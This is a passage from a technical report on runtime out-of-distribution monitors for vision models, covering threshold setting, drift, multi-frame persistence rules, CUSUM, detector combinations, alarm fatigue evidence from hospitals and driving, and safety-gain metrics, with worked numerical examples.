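Recall is an average over a particular mixture of OOD inputs. An engineer might set the threshold at 1.64 to catch 95% of known OOD frames. If a new kind of object scores only 1 higher than normal frames on average, recall on that object is 26%. The false positive rate is still 5%, because it depends only on normal frames.

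Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the choice of OOD images for tuning can considerably change a detector's error rate, and even which detector ranks first. Their method uses no OOD images. It trains several copies of the network, each without a few of the known classes, and tunes the detector to flag the missing classes as OOD on average. It consistently beat tuning on random noise or adversarial images for detectors with many parameters, and did about as well for simple ones. But the missing classes come from the same dataset as the rest, so good recall on them is weak evidence that the detector will catch images taken through a dirty lens.

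Choosing a different detector doesn't avoid the problem. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors, and the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings.

### A threshold for each class

A single threshold can hide large differences between classes. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) compared one threshold for all images with a separate threshold for each predicted class, aiming for a 5% false positive rate in both cases. They count normal images as positives, so the figures below are converted. Recall is averaged over many OOD datasets.

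| Known images and score | Highest rate in any class, one threshold | Highest rate in any class, class thresholds | Recall, one threshold | Recall, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest raw output | 8.8% | 5.1% | 61% | 58% |
| ImageNet, largest raw output | 27.1% | 10.0% | 43% | 35% |
| Traffic signs, largest raw output | 24.1% | 6.7% | 67% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, KNN | 67.5% | 6.7% | 51% | 39% |
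| Traffic signs, one-class SVM | 99.2% | 6.7% | 17% | 34% |

The one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal data, rejected nearly every normal image of one type of sign, although its overall false positive rate was about 5%. A driver on a road with many of those signs would get almost constant false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each class prevents this. It usually lowers recall slightly, though KNN's recall fell by 12 percentage points and the SVM's rose by 17.

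With a separate threshold for each class, the false alarm rates on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation across classes of only 0.03 percentage points. This looks too small, because chance alone would produce about 0.7 points with about 1,000 test images per class. Guarrera and colleagues presumably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds. The rates would vary more on new images.

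Setting a separate threshold for each class also requires far more data. A conformal threshold with a 0.1% false alarm rate needs 999 normal images per class, or about 43,000 for 43 types of sign, and there may never be that many images of rare signs. An engineer could pool rare classes under one threshold, but the false alarm rate would then vary between classes in the pool.

Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, set class thresholds for images of mouse liver. They capped the share of diseased tissue that the system could classify as healthy, then minimised false alarms. The system missed 0.16% of diseased tissue and flagged 0.35% of healthy tissue. If 1% of tissue were diseased, about 74% of its alarms would be correct. Most of the diseases were in the training data, which made the task easier than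 pure OOD detection. Some of the healthy tissue that the system rated most abnormal was low in glycogen or at the edge of the sample.

### Thresholds updated by human labels

If people check the alarms anyway, their answers can improve the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, built a system that does this for settings like medical scans. The "false positives" in the title are OOD inputs that the monitor accepts, which this report calls misses. Capping their rate at 5% guarantees a recall of at least 95%, and the system is designed to keep false alarms as low as that cap allows. They wanted the cap because a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate caught only 4% to 40% of OOD inputs on the OpenOOD benchmark.

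The system works as follows:

1. At the start, it raises an alarm on every input, and an expert labels each one.
2. Later, the expert labels every alarm and a random 20% of the accepted inputs. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, to represent those nobody checked.
3. From these labels, the system estimates the miss rate at every possible threshold and adds a safety margin that shrinks as labels accumulate.
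4. It chooses the threshold with the fewest alarms at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.

Finding the first usable threshold can take a long time. In simulations, it took the system 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 354 OOD inputs, so at a base rate of 1% an expert would have to label roughly 35,000 inputs before the monitor accepted any on its own. Even the ideal threshold on that simulated data would raise a false alarm on about 11% of normal inputs, because the scores of normal and OOD inputs overlap.

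*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reduces the overlap by also using the labels to retrain the score. When the system started from the energy score, retraining raised the share of normal images it accepted by more than 40% compared with updating the threshold alone. Retraining also needed more labels at the start. When the OOD inputs changed abruptly, the retrained score at first missed more of them than the fixed score did, because it had specialised in the old kind.

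Both papers prove their guarantees only for a fixed distribution of OOD inputs. Their experiments use a smaller safety margin than the proofs require, so the good results are evidence that the practical version works, but the guarantees don't cover it. To handle changes in the distribution, Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from recent labels only. Using a shorter window of labels makes it possible to detect a change sooner, but it also widens the margin, which causes more false alarms.

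### When normal conditions drift

The false positive rate of any threshold set on normal images is reliable only if later normal images are similar. If a new season or an ageing camera raises all normal scores in the bell-curve example by half a standard deviation, a false positive rate of 5% rises to 12.6%, 1% to 3.4% and 0.1% to 0.48%. The relative increase is largest for the strictest threshold, which gives nearly five times as many false alarms. The stricter conformal threshold and the clean run of 3,000 images have the same limitation, because both rely on images collected under the original conditions.

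Class thresholds still work when the mix of classes changes, for example when a car moves from a city to a motorway, but not when the signs fade. A cost-based threshold fails if either the scores or the base rate changes, since both affect q. With human labels, drift in normal images does not affect the guaranteed recall, because recall depends only on OOD inputs. But the number of false alarms has no cap, and experts have to label every extra one. Yamada and colleagues estimate the false alarm rate from a fixed set of normal images, so drift makes that estimate out of date too.

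In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a preprint covering 96 combinations of models and data, Balachandran (2026) found that even ordinary differences between training and test data can double the false positive rate. Thresholds set on training data for a rate of 10% gave 19.4% on average, while those set on held-out test data gave 10.0%.

Letting the monitor update itself without labels can make detection worse. Balachandran tested detectors that add the most suspicious recent inputs to a list of OOD examples. When real OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the list soon consisted of normal inputs, which made similar normal inputs look suspicious. The AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

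A safer method, also from Balachandran, limits the total number of alarms. If at most 5% of recent inputs are OOD and the target false positive rate is 10%, the monitor may raise an alarm on 9.5% of all inputs. Even if every alarm were false, the false positive rate would be at most 10%. With an additional margin for sampling error, this method kept the rate at 4.2% on average, but the monitor typically reached only about two thirds of the recall of a threshold set with correct labels.

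Balachandran proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Without labels, a monitor cannot distinguish normal images that have become stranger from OOD inputs that resemble strange normal images. If a share π of inputs is OOD, a method that keeps the false positive rate at α under drift can guarantee a recall of at most α / (π + α(1 − π)). This limit is 69% when α is 10% and π is 5%, and 50% when both are 1%. A person can tell the two cases apart by labeling recent images. 99 recent normal images are enough to recompute a conformal threshold for a 1% false positive rate, though one such set in 20 would give an actual rate above 3%.

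## Combining frames, rules and a second detector

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more of the inputs it should reject. An engineer can avoid many of those misses by giving the monitor more evidence, such as several frames instead of one, several rules for the same hazard, or a second detector that checks each alarm. The benefit is smaller when the new evidence is often wrong on the same inputs as the old.

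### Three alarms in five frames

Under a persistence rule, the system reacts only when a condition fails repeatedly. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on single frames, and the system reacts when at least three of the last five frames raise an alarm. If each frame raises an alarm independently with probability p, the chance of at least k alarms in five frames is

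Σ C(5, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of five. For k = 3, this gives 0.12% when p is 5% and 99.1% when p is 90%. The table assumes that the monitor should reject either all five frames or none of them.

| Alarms needed | False positive rate | Recall | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 5% | 90% | 15.4% |
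| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.999% | 4.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% | 30.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% | 99.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% | over 99.9% |

Recall rises from 90% to 99.1% partly because the monitor uses five frames instead of one. A monitor that responded to a single alarm in those five frames would miss almost nothing, but it would raise a false alarm in more than a fifth of normal windows. Compared with that monitor, the 3-of-5 rule removes nearly all the false alarms and lowers recall by less than one percentage point.

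The rule also lowers recall when recall on single frames is below 50%, and improves it only above that level. If the monitor flags 40% of the frames that show a particular object, the chance of at least three alarms in five frames is 32%.

### Why consecutive frames are not independent

At ten frames a second, five frames cover less than half a second, and the images are nearly identical. If a colour network misclassifies a red sign in evening light as brown, it will probably do the same in the next frame. Random sensor noise changes between frames, so a persistence rule removes the brief false alarms it causes but keeps those caused by the scene.

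Suppose that in half of all windows the five frames are so alike that they all give the same result, and in the other half they are independent. The correlation between any two frames is then 0.5. The false positive rate of the 3-of-5 rule is half of 5% plus half of 0.12%, or about 2.6%.

| Correlation between frames | False positive rate | Recall | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
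| 0 | 0.12% | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 94.6% | 27.2% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 90.9% | 16.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 15.4% |

Real frames may be correlated in other ways, so an engineer should test the complete rule on recorded drives instead of calculating its error rate from single frames. Taking frames further apart makes them less alike but delays the system's decision.

If frames are independent, the 3-of-5 rule raises an alarm by the third frame in 73% of cases, by the fourth in 95% and by the fifth in 99%. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres between the first and third frames, and 11 metres between the first and fifth. An object visible in only two frames never causes an alarm.

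### The present, the near past and the near future

How much delay is acceptable depends on the rest of the system. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that in many industrial systems a single wrong prediction cannot cause an accident, because the designers have removed every single point of failure. An error that persists is more dangerous, since another component may fail while it lasts. They therefore propose monitoring over three timescales:

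- Present-time monitoring tests the current value against its limits.
- Near-past monitoring looks for patterns over several recent cycles, such as an output that starts to oscillate.
- Near-future monitoring follows a trend and warns before the value crosses a limit.

Near-future monitoring could recover some of the time a persistence rule loses. Suppose the limit on a blur score is 0.80 and the score has risen steadily from 0.60 to 0.70 over five frames. If the trend continues, the score will reach the limit in another five frames, so the monitor could warn half a second early. However, a line fitted to a few noisy frames can cross the limit even when the score never would, which would cause new false alarms.

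In 2023, Kaakai and Raffi had results only for present-time rules. They monitored a classifier that inspects photographs of car welds. The rules set limits on brightness and blur, based on tests of where the classifier's performance dropped. LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated the rules on 11,000 images and decided that the monitor should reject those with medium or strong degradation.

| Degradation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
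|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% | 0.80 |
| Too dark | 99% | 79% | 0.88 |
| Too bright | 100% | 75% | 0.85 |

Kaakai and Raffi acknowledge that the rules raise too many false alarms. They don't report how many images were degraded, so the false positive rate is uncertain. It would be 26% to 45% if half the images were degraded, and 3% to 5% if a tenth were. Several cameras photograph each weld from different angles, so a vote across views might help more than a vote across consecutive video frames.

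### Moving averages and CUSUM

A persistence rule counts alarms and ignores how far each score was from its threshold. A moving average uses the scores themselves. If the scores of M frames have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies their standard deviation by

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

In the earlier bell-curve example, OOD frames score 3.29 standard deviations above normal ones on average. Averaging four independent frames would double that separation to 6.58. If the frames' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the separation rises only to 4.16, and averaging more frames cannot raise it above 4.65.

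CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence over time. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates the total with each new score x:

Sₜ₊₁ = max(0, Sₜ + xₜ − ω)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose ω is 0.75, τ is 1.2 and normal frames score 0.5. Each normal frame subtracts 0.25, so S stays at its minimum of zero. If the score rises to 1.0 and stays there, each frame adds 0.25 and S passes 1.2 on the fifth frame. A single spike of 1.5 adds 0.75, which the next three normal frames cancel. A lasting rise to 0.7 never causes an alarm, because it is still below ω.

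*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) used these values of ω and τ to detect sudden changes in a simulated drive. Its detector is a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of variables and rebuilds the image from them. The score measures how far the distributions of the five most informative variables are from a standard bell curve. CUSUM, applied to a 20-frame moving average of this score, detected a change in brightness after about 11 frames.

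To detect images unlike the training data, they used a longer calculation:

1. Compute the score of the new frame.
2. Find its p-value, the share of 2,000 calibration images that score at least as high.
3. Combine the last 20 p-values into a martingale, a number that becomes very large when the p-values stay low.
4. Apply CUSUM to the logarithm of the martingale, with ω = 14 and τ = 100.

The martingale is

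M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε − 1) dε,

where the product covers the last 20 p-values. If all 20 were 0.5, its natural logarithm would be about −2. If all were 0.1, it would be about 8, still too low for CUSUM to grow. If all were 0.01, it would be about 39, and CUSUM would pass its threshold within a few frames.

Like a conformal threshold, the martingale is valid only if the frames are exchangeable. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that video frames are not exchangeable, so they assume exchangeability only within a short window. But their car moved at 0.5 m/s, so 20 frames covered less than 0.8 metres of road. If all 20 frames had the same p-value, the logarithm of the martingale would exceed 14 whenever that p-value was below about 0.06. About 6% of normal scenes would then make CUSUM grow for as long as they lasted. Calibrating on whole episodes, as Robot-WATCHDOG does, would reduce this problem.

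In the 2021 tests, the detector had an F1 of 97.0% on a normal scene, a scene with heavy rain and high brightness, and a scene on a new road. The average delay across the OOD scenes was 12.6 frames. A detector with that delay and no false alarms would have a recall of 94.6% and an F1 of 97.2%, so the delay alone could account for most of the error. The delay was about one second, in which the simulated car moved half a metre, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 27 metres in that time.

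The paper describes precision and recall correctly in words but swaps their formulas, giving precision as TP / (TP + FN) and recall as TP / (TP + FP). The swap does not affect F1, which treats the two equally, but it makes the separate figures ambiguous. For example, the paper reports 46% precision for recognising that neither rain nor brightness had made the new road unusual, but this figure is actually recall if it was calculated with the printed formula.

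Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the method on 100 real street images. It raised no alarms on the 30 normal images and flagged 65 of the 70 OOD ones, missing the first five because of the delay. The OOD images showed streets without pedestrians or without traffic, so the alarms did not necessarily indicate danger.

### Counting how often each rule fires

A monitor can also compare a whole batch of inputs with the training data. *Rule-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (De Bernardi, Narteni et al., 2024) does this with rules that a classifier has learned for its ordinary task. For example, a rule might predict an engine fault if two sensor readings are both high. A change in how often inputs satisfy a rule may be suspicious, even though an input that satisfies it is not suspicious in itself.

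The method works as follows:

1. Learn a set of rules from the training data.
2. Divide the training data into 50 batches of 5,000 samples. For each batch, record the share of samples that satisfy each rule. These shares form a histogram with one bar per rule.
3. Compare every pair of training histograms using several measures of difference, and record the smallest and largest value of each measure.
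4. During operation, build a histogram from the latest 5,000 samples and compare it with each training histogram.
5. Raise an alarm if most of the comparisons fall outside the training range for at least one measure.

The simplest measure adds up the differences between the bars. If three rules apply to 40%, 30% and 10% of a training batch and to 20%, 30% and 35% of a new batch, the total difference is 0.20 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.45.

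De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues tested the method on sensor data from aircraft engines, simulated platoons of connected vehicles and network traffic, but not on images. Their 2023 preprint, *Rule-based out-of-distribution detection*, gives the following ranges for the total difference.

| New data | Between training batches | Between training and new batches |
|---|---|---|
| Two very different engines | 0.09–0.20 | 3.16–3.26 |
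| A similar engine | 0.09–0.20 | 1.16–1.40 |
| Vehicles with longer communication delays | 0.02–0.12 | 3.80–3.90 |
| A different kind of hidden network traffic | 0.002–0.090 | 1.63–1.77 |

The ranges don't overlap, so this measure caught every OOD batch. The classifier still worked fairly well on the similar engine, with error rates of 18% and 27% for the two classes, compared with 18% and 22% on its own engine. An engineer who wanted to predict model errors might therefore consider many of the alarms on the similar engine false.

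Batches help because chance variations average out. If a rule applies to 30% of normal samples, its measured share has a standard error of 0.65 percentage points with 5,000 samples and 1.45 points with 1,000. When De Bernardi and colleagues reduced the batches for the engine data to 1,000 samples, the detector raised many false alarms, presumably because the ranges still came from larger batches. Using fewer than 50 training batches also increased false alarms.

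The published false positive rate of zero is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. The preprint defines a false alarm as an alarm on a training batch, but the training ranges already include every difference between those batches. The zero in its table also conflicts with its text, which reports some false alarms for the version with a single new batch. The preprint attributes these partly to step 5, which raises an alarm if even one measure is outside its range. This step also prevents misses. On the vehicle data, one measure missed 8% of the OOD batches, but the others caught them all.

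Batching with rule counts also helped other detectors. A nearest-neighbour detector with a false positive rate of at most 5% caught only 6% of the OOD network samples and 4% of the samples from the similar engine when it judged them one at a time, but it caught every batch when it used the rule-count histograms. Both the features and the number of samples changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the rules.

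The monitor is too slow for most uses that require a quick reaction. Even for a very different engine, it needed at least 200 new samples before it raised an alarm. At ten camera frames a second, collecting those samples would take 20 seconds, and a full batch would take more than eight minutes. The method could suit slow changes, such as a new season or an ageing camera, but a single unfamiliar object would barely change the histogram.

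### Any rule, all rules or a vote

A monitor with several rules can raise an alarm when any rule is broken, when all are broken, or when enough of them are. Suppose three independent rules each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Alarm when | False positive rate | Recall | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule is broken | 14.3% | 99.9% | 6.6% |
| At least two are broken | 0.7% | 97.2% | 57.5% |
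| All three are broken | 0.01% | 72.9% | 98.3% |

The vote looks like the best compromise, but only because all three rules are equally good at detecting the same inputs. A brightness rule and a blur rule detect different problems. If the monitor rejected only images that failed both rules, it would accept a sharp image that was far too dark.

In 2021, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested separate detectors for rain and brightness. Each usually missed a change in the other condition, but raising an alarm when either detector did caught both changes. A vote is therefore better suited to several rules for one hazard. For different hazards, the engineer usually has to accept an alarm from any rule and limit each rule's false positive rate.

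Correlated errors matter as much between detectors as they do between frames. Three brightness measures computed from the same pixels are likely to fail together, so a vote among them adds little. A camera and a radar are more likely to fail at different times.

### Votes and joint scores on image benchmarks

In 2024, Novello and colleagues tested combinations of up to four learned scores from a set of 28. In their majority vote, every detector has the same false positive rate and a tie counts as an alarm. One vote is therefore enough to raise an alarm with two detectors (an "any" rule), and two votes are enough with four.

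They also combined scores through their joint distribution. The monitor finds the share of normal images that score at or below the new image on every detector, and raises an alarm when that share exceeds a threshold. Suppose two scores are independent on normal images. An image at the 90th percentile of both gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one at the 99th percentile of one and the 50th of the other gets about 0.50. An alarm requires every score to be fairly high, so this is a softer version of the "all" rule. A copula, a formula for how variables depend on each other, can give a smoother estimate of the joint distribution.

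The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. "Near" images resemble the known classes more closely than "far" images do. Novello and colleagues used the same search method to choose the detectors in the last two columns.

| Test | Best single detector | Majority vote | Copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7% | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
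| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

The simple vote did about as well as the copula on several tests. The AUROC does not give the number of false alarms, but it can be roughly converted to recall at a fixed false positive rate. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, the vote's AUROC gain on near images for ImageNet-200 would raise recall from about 40% to 48% at a false positive rate of 5%. At a 1% base rate, precision would rise only from 7.5% to 8.9%.

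Novello and colleagues also chose the combinations using other images from the same OOD datasets, an advantage that a deployed system would lack. When they used separate outlier datasets instead, many combinations still beat the single detectors. Using more than four scores brought little or no improvement. Combining detectors can also worsen performance, as it did for the ensemble that was less precise than a single detector on AI-generated images.

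### Checking each alarm a second time

In a two-stage monitor, a fast detector examines every frame, and a second check examines only the frames that the detector flags. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the second keeps 98% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones. The table shows the result for 10,000 frames, of which the monitor should reject 100.

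| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 95 | 495 | 95% | 16.1% |
| Both stages | 93.1 | 49.5 | 93.1% | 65.3% |

The second check removes 90% of the false alarms and lowers recall by less than two percentage points. In the bell-curve example, a stricter threshold that removed as many would lower recall to 76%. The second check loses less recall because it adds information.

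The second detector can run on slower hardware or use a larger network because it processes only 590 of the 10,000 frames. But the system may need to react quickly to those frames, so the engineer still has to count the second detector's processing time as part of the delay.

The 98% and 10% shares have to be measured on frames that raised an alarm in the first stage. A check that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary frames may wrongly flag far more of the unusual ones that reach it. If it kept half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, precision would be only 27%. At the first stage's false-alarm rate, collecting 1,000 false alarms to test the check would take about 20,000 normal frames.

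The second check also cannot recover anything the first stage missed, so the engineer may want to loosen the first threshold. In the bell-curve example, a first-stage false positive rate of 10% gives a first-stage recall of 97.8%. If the second check kept the same shares of true and false alarms as before, the whole monitor would have a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 49%.

The lighting check in Ma and colleagues' lens-cover monitor is a second stage of this kind. LogicOOD's continuous score serves the opposite purpose because it can only add alarms.

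### Learned monitors in place of fixed limits

A network can also learn how to combine the evidence. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) replaces fixed limits on activations with a trained monitor that receives the original image, the classifier's internal features, and an image that a generator builds from those features and the predicted class. The idea comes from hardware safety, where engineers run a function and its inverse and check that the results agree. If the classifier has processed the image correctly, the generator should produce a similar image.

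The monitored models were ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The images to reject included handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and textures, along with adversarial attacks and CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got wrong. The researchers also blurred, brightened, rotated or added noise to images until the classifier failed. This should reduce false alarms on harmless changes, because the monitor learns to reject an altered image only if the change causes an error.

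The 2024 preprint reports a balanced accuracy of 99.52%, which is the average of recall and the share of acceptable images that the monitor accepts, so the false positive rate is at most 0.96%. At a 1% base rate, precision would be about 51% if all the errors were false alarms and 68% if the two error rates were equal. The paper counts acceptable images as the positive class, but this does not affect the balanced accuracy.

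Most of the useful information came from the original image. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 25%, while adding the features and the generated image raised accuracy by only about 4%. The monitor may therefore have learned mainly to recognise the kinds of unsuitable image in its training data, and would then be less reliable on new kinds. Unlike a box monitor, it also needs examples of images to reject. An engineer cannot read the reason for an alarm from its weights.

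The monitor had the most trouble with ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got wrong. Such images account for most of a model's errors when OOD inputs are rare, so the balanced accuracy probably overstates how well the monitor would catch errors in normal use.

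## What false alarms cost in operation

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour. If all of them are acceptable, a false positive rate of 1% produces 1,080 false alarm frames an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds on average. An operator might be interrupted about a thousand times or only a handful, depending on how closely those frames are grouped in time.

### From frames to alarm episodes

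An alarm episode is a group of alarm frames that the system or the operator deals with once. It starts with the first alarm frame and ends when the monitor has raised no alarm for a chosen time, such as one second. If a monitor raises alarms from 0 to 0.5 seconds, from 0.7 to 1.0 seconds and from 9.0 to 9.1 seconds, a one-second gap puts the first two in one episode and the last in another. Without this minimum gap, one patch of glare could count as dozens of alarms when the score hovers around its threshold.

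If r is the number of frames per second and L the average number of alarm frames in a false episode, then

false episodes per hour = 3,600 × r × FPR / L

At 30 frames a second, a false positive rate of 1% produces 36 false episodes an hour if each contains 30 alarm frames, and about four if each contains 300. Limiting the monitor to one false episode an hour, at 30 alarm frames each, requires a false positive rate of 0.028% or less. Similarity between consecutive frames weakens a persistence rule, but it also groups false alarms into fewer interruptions.

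Precision can differ greatly depending on whether an engineer counts frames or episodes. Suppose that in one hour a monitor raises one correct alarm lasting 300 frames and 20 false alarms lasting three frames each. Then 83% of its alarm frames are correct, but only one of its 21 alarm episodes is. The second figure is closer to what an operator experiences. Recall changes too, because an alarm that starts too late to brake is a miss, however many correct alarm frames follow.

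Many false alarms are short. In a neonatal unit in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor of a slow process could avoid many of these by waiting before it sounds an alarm. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so its monitor can wait only a much shorter time.

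### How operators respond to frequent alarms

Much of the measured evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours between August 2012 and July 2013. They measured how long a nurse took to respond to a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room, and compared this with how many alarms for the same patient had required no action in the previous two hours.

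| Alarms that required no action | Intensive care, modelled time | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled time | Ward, observed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

In intensive care, the modelled response time and the observed median both rise steeply with the number of alarms. On the ward, the modelled time doubles, but the observed median is lowest in the group with the most alarms. The delay on the ward came from the slowest responses. Nurses responded to three quarters of the alarms within 17.8 minutes in the first group and within 57.6 minutes in the last. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so nurses with many alarms may have been slower partly because they were busier.

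About 76% of the intensive care alarms for clinical conditions described the patient's state accurately, but only 13% required action. An OOD detector could similarly tire an operator by correctly flagging unusual images that the monitored model handles well.

Hospital staff ignore some alarms more than others. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that in a later study, nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when it required action. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments, where each nurse had 10 to 18 alarms an hour. Their results imply that with 100 more alarms an hour, staff would take about 21 seconds longer to confirm a less severe alarm and less than one second longer to confirm a severe one. The researchers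 could not tell which alarms were false.

Results for drivers are mixed. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alert moved over more slowly at the next alert than drivers who had received only true alerts, but two false alerts slowed them no more than one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 study, participants ignored warning sounds whether the sounds were fairly reliable or not. That paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

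A simple model shows how much fatigue could matter. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* repeats the rule that people respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they consider 90% reliable, and to about 10% if they consider it 10% reliable. If operators followed this rule exactly, the share of OOD frames they responded to would equal recall times precision. In the bell-curve example with 1% OOD frames, they would respond to only 15% of the OOD frames at the threshold with 95% recall and 16% precision. They would respond to 49% at the strictest threshold in that table, which has 58% recall and 85% precision. The hospital results suggest that the rule is too pessimistic when people can tell a serious alarm from the rest, which a remote operator who receives only a warning light may be unable to do.

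### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

When the system reacts without a person, the cost of a false alarm depends on the reaction. The F-measure does not reflect this, because it treats a brief slowdown and an emergency stop alike. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, score the consequences instead. They give each prediction a safety return, which adds up how safe the system's later states are, and a mission return, which adds up its later progress on its task. Three measures follow from these returns, each averaged over all inputs:

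- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety return of a perfect model minus that of the monitored system.
- Availability cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. If an engineer scores each of n images separately and counts every model error as equally harmful, the measures reduce to the familiar counts:

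safety gain = TP / n

residual hazard = FN / n

availability cost = FP / n

Recall is then the safety gain divided by the model's error rate, and the false positive rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct predictions. The full definitions of safety gain and availability cost are more useful because they can include what happens after the alarm.

In 2022, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that had to stop when a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The monitor checked image contrast and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, most with a fault such as smoke, rain or missing pixels.

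| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor had a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of about 9% on individual images. In the driving runs, it prevented half the accidents but cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because the first alarm ended the drive. A car that could set off again after a short stop would lose far less time. The reduction in accidents is uncertain, because 15% of 53 runs is only about eight accidents.

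A false alarm can also make the system less safe. Guerin and colleagues tested a drone that had lost its position and needed to land away from roads and buildings. The monitor examined each proposed landing spot at full resolution and rejected any that seemed to contain a forbidden area. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. When each spot was scored separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195, which are presumably recall and the miss rate because they add up to one. When only the spot where the drone would land was scored, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. The monitor therefore removed only about a third of the hazard, and some of its false alarms rejected the only safe place to land.

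More recent work uses the same three measures, including *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor built from fuzzy rules.

### When the lower F-measure is the better choice

Suppose a vision model makes 100 errors in 10,000 separate situations. An engineer can set its monitor to a loose threshold, which catches 95 errors and raises 495 false alarms, or a strict one, which catches 76 errors and raises 50 false alarms. F1 is 0.28 for the loose threshold and 0.67 for the strict one.

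The collision rates in these two examples are invented and far too high for a real vehicle. In the first, a farm robot slows down after each alarm and loses five seconds. Slowing down always prevents a collision, and one missed error in five causes one. In the second, the same monitor runs in a car on a motorway, where every alarm triggers an emergency stop. One stop in 20 causes a collision, whether or not the alarm was correct, and one missed error in five still causes one.

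| | No monitor | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | – | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Robot: expected collisions | 20 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Robot: time lost to false alarms | 0 | 41 min | 4 min |
| Car: expected collisions | 20 | 30.5 | 11.1 |

For the robot, the loose threshold is better despite its lower F1, unless 37 minutes of work matter more than preventing about four collisions. For the car, the strict threshold is better because the loose one causes more collisions than having no monitor, so its safety gain is negative.

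### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

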